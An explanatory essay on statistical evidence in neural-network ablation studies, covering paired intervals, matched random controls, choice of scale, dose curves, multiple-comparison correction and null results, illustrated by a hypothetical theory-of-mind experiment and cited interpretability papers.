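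Many problems also have several correct solutions. If Maxi has to take his money and his bag before going to the shop, he can pick them up in either order. A program that accepts only one order would mark the other as a failure, so an ablation that merely changed the model's preference would appear to destroy its ability to plan. The repair is to carry out the plan and see whether it works. Write a state s as a set of facts, such as where the bag is, and let pre(a) be the facts that must hold before action a. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid if

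pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every step i, and goal ⊆ sₙ

where sᵢ is the state after step i. Researchers can also record the first step that fails and how much longer the plan is than the shortest one. An ablated model that finds only roundabout routes has lost something different from one that tries to walk through walls.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* uses this kind of check to produce its verified records. A language model translates a story's events into a formal planning language, and a program carries out each action whose preconditions hold. With such a record, accuracy on MMToM-QA, a test about people's beliefs and goals in a household, rose from 61% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

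A model can also fail a planning task because it loses track of the situation. In Sokoban, it may choose a sensible sequence of moves but have the wrong position for a box it has pushed. Researchers can test for this without requiring the model to plan, for example by asking where the box is after a given series of moves. They can also supply the position after every move. If an ablation then no longer hurts performance, the ablated component was more likely tracking the board than planning.

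Such help needs its own control. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) split complex questions about images and videos into simpler ones, then gave 12 models correct answers, incorrect answers or no answers to the simpler questions. Correct answers raised accuracy from 41% to 72% on tasks that require high-level reasoning. But 10 of the 12 models also did better on these tasks when given incorrect answers, so part of the benefit may come from seeing the problem broken into steps. The corresponding control for Sokoban would give the model wrong positions in the same format.

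A model may also find a good plan but write it in the wrong notation. One-move puzzles with answers in the same notation show whether an ablation has damaged the model's ability to use that notation. Researchers should count unreadable plans separately from invalid ones, because the grading software may be at fault. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, the translation of one story listed a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program rejected the action of opening it. The record stopped there, although the story itself made sense.

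## What change in a score counts as evidence?

A hypothetical researcher suspects that ten attention heads carry information about characters' beliefs to the end of a story. She gives a model 400 two-option questions, half false-belief items and half matching true-belief items. The model answers 80% correctly when intact and 70% with the ten heads disabled. The ten-point drop could occur because the model can no longer track beliefs, but it could also come from chance, general damage to the model, or how she picked the heads.

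### Lost and gained items

Disabling the heads changed whether the model was right on 80 questions. It lost 60 that it had answered correctly and gained 20 that it had got wrong. Because both scores come from the same questions, the uncertainty depends on these changes. With L items lost, G gained and n in total,

drop = (L − G) / n

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

The drop is 10 points, with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% interval is about 4.3 points either way, from 5.7 to 14.3. If she treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the interval would be 6 points either way. McNemar's test uses the same 80 items. If the ablation made gains and losses equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen about once in 100,000 experiments.

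This assumes that the questions are independent, and stories written from the same template usually aren't. Suppose there are 20 templates with 20 items each, and the changes within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval grows to 7.3 points either way. The drop would still be distinguishable from zero, but barely. Resampling whole templates instead of single questions accounts for this correlation.

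### Would other heads have done the same?

The researcher now disables ten heads at random, and repeats this with 20 different sets. These random ablations cost 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and two of them cost at least 10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, recommends a rank p-value for such comparisons. If k of B random controls do at least as well as the selected component on the chosen measure (here, the size of the drop), then

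p = (1 + k) / (B + 1) = 3/21 ≈ 0.14

So the drop is real, but the experiment hasn't shown that it is special to these ten heads. The two results don't conflict, because the interval of 4.3 points reflects how the drop might vary across other questions of the same kind, while the p-value compares these heads with other heads. If she tested 4,000 questions, the interval would narrow, but she would learn little more about how unusual the heads are.

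More random sets would give a more precise estimate. Two out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 32%, and with 20 sets the p-value can't be lower than 1/21 (0.048). *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages its random control over ten sets and describes such baselines as common practice. Ten sets give a useful average, but the lowest possible rank p-value is 1/11. Huang obtained 1,000 controls with little compute by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once and then averaging the effects of random groups of five. Because this method ablates only one head at a time, it can't show what happens when redundant heads are disabled together.

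### What the controls should match

Random components make a poor comparison if they differ from the selected ones in obvious ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) looked for the components that matter most for each of six tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward blocks were only about 4% of the candidates but as much as 41% of a selected set. An unrestricted random draw would have been almost all attention heads, so the paper matched its random controls to the selected components by type as well as number.

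The change in score also depends on where the model is perturbed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studied image classifiers on 50,000 pictures. In one model, perturbations of about equal size relative to the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another. Perturbing a selected head in a fragile layer will therefore lower the score more than perturbing random heads in sturdier layers, regardless of what information the selected head carries.

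To also match the size of the perturbation, they computed the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output and shuffled it across the units. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation of a block lowered the score by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation lowered the score by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the control can reveal a difference when there is one. However, shuffling can put large values into units whose values are normally small, which may do extra damage. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change lowered the score by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation.

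A single draw can mislead here too. For the first block of another model, Swin-T, the estimated extra harm from the real ablation was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 points when averaged over ten.

Researchers also have to decide whether random sets may include the selected components. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four published circuits (subnetworks said to perform a particular task) against 100 random ones of the same size. Disabling any of the four did significantly more damage than disabling random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, including the selected circuit, the difference was no longer significant for one of the four.

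Even a well-matched random control may be too easy to beat, because it skips the procedure used to select the direction being tested. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added to multiple-choice questions a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 points more often. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models use the sentence again when they explain their answers. In the most promising case, pushing activations along a direction that encoded the endorsed option had a clearly larger effect than pushing along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels by the otherwise identical procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

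Our researcher could do the same by shuffling the labels that mark which stories are about beliefs, then selecting ten heads again and disabling them. If that lowers the score by 9 points, her procedure tends to find important heads regardless of how the stories are labeled.

### A control test and three scales

The researcher also needs to know what else the ablation harmed. Suppose a control test has 400 four-option questions about the stories' physical details. After the ablation, accuracy on this test falls from 85% to 76%, with 54 answers changing from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The raw drops are similar, at 10 points on the main test and 9 on the control, which looks like general damage.

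But guessing gives 50% on the belief test and only 25% on the control test. The model was 30 points above chance on beliefs and lost 10 of them, or 33%. On the control test it was 60 points above chance and lost 9, or 15%. Now the heads look more than twice as important for beliefs. A third scale, the log-odds of a correct answer, gives the opposite order:

| Scale | Belief test | Control test | Difference (95% interval) |
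|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 9 | 1 (−5 to 7) |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 33% | 15% | 18 points (4 to 33) |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.04 (−0.40 to 0.31) |

The same answers support "no difference" on two scales and a statistically significant difference on the third. Each scale can be defended. The share above chance makes sense if the model either can answer a question or picks among the options with equal probability. Log-odds make sense if the ablation subtracts a fixed amount from the model's margin. A researcher can't tell from these percentages which assumption is right, so if she chooses a scale after seeing the table, she can pick the one that gives the conclusion she wants. She has to choose the scale beforehand and report the others as secondary.

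Kousar and Zia had this problem when they compared MambaVision with Swin-T. In absolute terms, what a block computed mattered much less in MambaVision, but as a share of each model's total damage, it mattered about equally in the smallest MambaVision (20%) and in Swin-T (24%). They set the threshold for the absolute comparison before the main runs and added one for the relative comparison after reviewers' comments, so they call the relative comparison descriptive. The result also depended on how they measured harm. In one block, the real ablation lowered accuracy more than the shuffled control did, but lowered the log-probability of the right answer less.

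A control test with the same difficulty and number of options as the main test avoids the dispute over which score fell further, because the answer is the same on every sensible scale.

### Selective compared with what?

The difference between the two drops is an interaction: it measures whether the effect of the ablation depends on the test. It needs a random control of its own, since one test may simply be more fragile than the other. For each set of heads, compute

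S = loss on belief test − loss on control test

and compare the selected set's S with the distribution for random sets. Suppose the random ablations cost 6 points on beliefs and 5 on the control test. Their average S is 1 point, the same as for the selected heads. Even on the scale that favours the researcher, random ablations produce a difference of 12 percentage points (20% against 8%), about two thirds of the 18 she found.

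Huang's comparison of copying with arithmetic was a test of this kind. The copying heads' S, measured in log-probability, was 0.139, and the average for random heads was 0.011. However, the copying heads' value was within the middle 90% of the random values, which ran from −0.130 to 0.163.

Another possible control is a component selected in the same way for a different ability. Li and Subramani disabled the circuit for each of their six tasks in turn and scored the model on all six. When the circuits were made of heads and feed-forward blocks, disabling most of them had a clearly larger effect than disabling random controls. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered the score by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit with one selection method, and by 5.4 points more with a second. Circuits made of individual neurons were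 far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

Comparing two ablations on the same test also produces a result that doesn't depend on the test's scale. Suppose disabling heads A leaves accuracy at 65% on the belief test and 84% on the control test, while disabling heads B leaves it at 79% and 68%. Disabling A does more harm than disabling B on the belief test and less on the control test, and this remains true however either test is rescaled, as long as higher accuracy still counts as better. This is a strong reason to look for double dissociations such as this one. Both differences still need intervals and random controls.

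### Raising the dose

Disabling exactly ten heads was an arbitrary choice. The researcher could rank the heads and disable the top 5, 10, 20 and 40, with random sets of each size for comparison:

| Heads disabled | Selected heads: points lost | Random heads: points lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| 40 | 27 | 23 | 4 |

The evidence is the gap between the curves, because more damage of any kind usually lowers the score more, so a rising curve alone proves little. The gap must eventually close here, since a model that starts at 80% on two-option questions can lose only 30 points before it is guessing. She could miss most of the difference if she tested only 40 heads, and she would exaggerate it if she tested every dose and reported only the one with the largest gap. She could instead decide in advance to compare the average loss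 over all four doses, about 15 points against 11, and rank the 15-point average against the same average for each random sequence.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used graded ablation to study everyday reasoning in Gemma-4-12B. In one scenario, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the model has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. They distinguished "content-sensitive" heads, which affect the answer when an irrelevant noun changes (a painting becomes a mountain), from "abstraction-sensitive" heads, which affect it when the relation changes (north becomes south). They zeroed more and more heads of each kind, up to half of all the model's heads, and measured how well the model's preferences still matched people's accuracy across scenarios.

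Disabling even a few content-sensitive heads weakened the match, but disabling abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than disabling random ones. The difference between the curves depended on how many heads were disabled (p < 0.001), and the pattern held in the combined results from 15 models. The pattern for accuracy was similar but weaker (p = 0.022).

The curves are more informative than a single ablation, but I think the p-values are probably too low. Each point uses only five random sets. Neighbouring points also share most of their heads, because the top 20 include the top 10, so they are not independent. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, while the random heads came from anywhere in the model. Random heads from the same layers would show how much of the gap is due to location.

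Curves can also bend for reasons unrelated to the ability. For two of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced the knocked-out activations with activations from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

### How many places did she look?

Two of the 20 random sets cost at least 10 points, so a random set has roughly a 10% chance of doing so. If the researcher had tried 20 candidate sets that were no better than random, the chance of finding at least one such drop would have been

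1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The usual warning is a 2009 neuroscience study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it tested very many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal alignment methods have all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

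Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest of these false positives. The Bonferroni method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance if none of them mattered. Bonferroni lowers that threshold to about 0.00005, which a rank p-value can reach only with more than 20,000 random draws. Holm's method is a little less strict. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and a slightly weaker one to the next, and it stops at the first failure. For five of the 12 blocks that Kousar and Zia tested in the smallest MambaVision, the interval for the difference between real and shuffled ablations excluded zero, but only one block remained significant after Holm's correction.

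A solution that takes less computation is to search on one half of the items and test the winner once on the other half. Huang did this, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a correlation of 0.974). The halves should use different templates. Trying different settings is also a search. For example, Wu and colleagues tried 25 sparsity levels for each model and reported the most damaging one.

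Correction doesn't help when the comparison is wrong. *The Dead Salmons* describes probes trained on every layer of BERT to detect whether a film review is positive. All of them beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters, presumably because much of the information about the words survives random layers. This control suits probes and localizers, but it can't replace random ablations, because a random network already performs at chance and ablating it can't meaningfully lower its score.

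A change in score is evidence about a head only if the code disabled that head. A matrix mixes each head's output with the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Huang found existing ablation code that set values to zero after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of one head. Its results barely correlated with those of the correct version (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

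### Does it happen again?

The 400 questions provide evidence about only one model. If the researcher repeats the experiment on ten models and the selected heads beat the random average in eight, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time. Ten versions of Llama would be weaker evidence than ten separately trained models, because they inherit many of the same components.

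Results change between models. Huang found no reliable specificity in GPT-2 small, but the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, gave specific effects that none of the 1,000 random controls matched. Whether the evidence supported a claim about "copying heads in language models" would have depended on which of the two was tested first.

Findings also need to be replicated with a different method of selecting components. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task in the same model, only 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Whether a component is included in a circuit may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

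### From weak to strong

Huang orders causal claims on a ladder, from correlation and readable information through an effect of intervening to a specific contribution and, at the top, a known role in the mechanism. For changes in a score, the middle of the ladder needs more rungs:

| Result | What it supports | The ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls, and the paired interval excludes zero | The ablation harms performance on this test | Yes |
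| On new items, it falls more than under nearly all matched random controls | These heads matter more for the test than comparable heads do | Not shown |
| The gap between belief test and control test also exceeds the gap under random controls | The damage is selective | Not shown |
| Other heads show the reverse pattern | The selectivity isn't due to one test being more fragile | Not tested |
| The pattern grows with the dose and recurs with new templates, selection methods and models | The result isn't peculiar to one experiment | Not tested |
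| In addition, exchanging the heads' activations changes answers as their supposed content predicts | The heads carry that content | Not tested |

Many published claims about theory of mind rely on the kinds of evidence in the first two rows. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, for example, perturbing the selected units lowered the score more than perturbing the controls did, but the controls produced about three quarters of that fall. The evidence in the last row can't replace that in the rows above, because a head can carry the chocolate's location both in Maxi's belief and in reality.

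### When nothing happens

Suppose the researcher disables ten other heads, and the model loses 42 items and gains 38. The score falls by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to +3.4. This isn't evidence that the heads don't matter, because a loss of 5 points would fit the data too.

To claim that an effect is negligible, she has to say in advance what size would be negligible and then show that the effect is smaller. If she chooses a margin of 3 points, the usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval to lie entirely between −3 and +3. Her interval runs from −4.7 to +2.7, so it fails the test. With the same rate of changed answers, she would need about 1,350 questions to establish whether the effect is that small. Kousar and Zia could set their margin at 0.1 points because they had 50,000 images and averaged over all the blocks.

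Even a precisely measured change of zero may only reflect redundancy. *The Dead Salmons* shows how to detect this with a minimal example. Two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Zeroing only one of them never changes the output, so one researcher could show that A is enough and B is dispensable, while another could show the reverse. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network does respond to A.

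Disabling a whole group of parts together can reveal backup among them. In the smallest MambaVision, disabling all six attention blocks together lowered the score by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the drops from disabling each block alone. For shuffled changes of the same size, aligned across blocks in the same way, the ratio was only 2.5.

A null result is more convincing when several kinds of intervention produce it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined a model of gene activity in which some attention heads seemed to encode which genes regulate which. Flattening the attention patterns of the top-ranked heads left the model's score essentially unchanged, and so did disabling feed-forward blocks. Disabling 20 random heads lowered the score slightly but significantly, so the top-ranked heads mattered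 less than random ones. These results are good evidence against a small set of "regulatory heads", although the information could still be spread across the network.

Eftekharizadeh proposes a deliberately modest rule: a failed test means "not established" for the place, strength and outcome tested, and no more than that.

### What if the ability is spread out?

Requiring clean dissociations could lead us to reject a real ability just because the network isn't modular. Theory of mind may depend on hundreds of components that each also serve other abilities, in which case disabling a few would have little effect and disabling many would harm those other abilities too.

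*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this picture. The researchers trained a small network on 36 tasks involving facts about animals, then estimated which combinations of its 24 task units could be turned off while it still did each task well. Knowing whether one unit was on or off in a successful combination reduced uncertainty about the task by only about 4%, while knowing the state of all 24 units reduced it by 83%.

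The objection is right about what a failed dissociation shows, but it doesn't justify keeping a claim about ten particular heads. Saying that these heads are for beliefs means claiming that they are specific to beliefs, and if the ability were spread out, that would be a reason to withdraw the claim.

An ability spread over many small contributions can still be tested, because together they can form a distinctive profile. In Nam and colleagues' network, the task could be identified quite well from the whole pattern, and nearly all of the structure came from units acting separately rather than in special combinations. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were also specific where larger components were not, although few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

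A researcher could split the belief items into two halves and add a control test of equal difficulty. She could then repeatedly disable a random half of the heads and use regression to estimate how much each head contributes to each of the three scores. If the estimates for the two sets of belief items correlate at 0.9 with each other but at 0.6 with equally reliable estimates for the control test, the model handles beliefs in a partly distinctive way even though no single head stands out. If all the correlations are about 0.9, the experiment has found no evidence of anything specific to beliefs at the level of heads.
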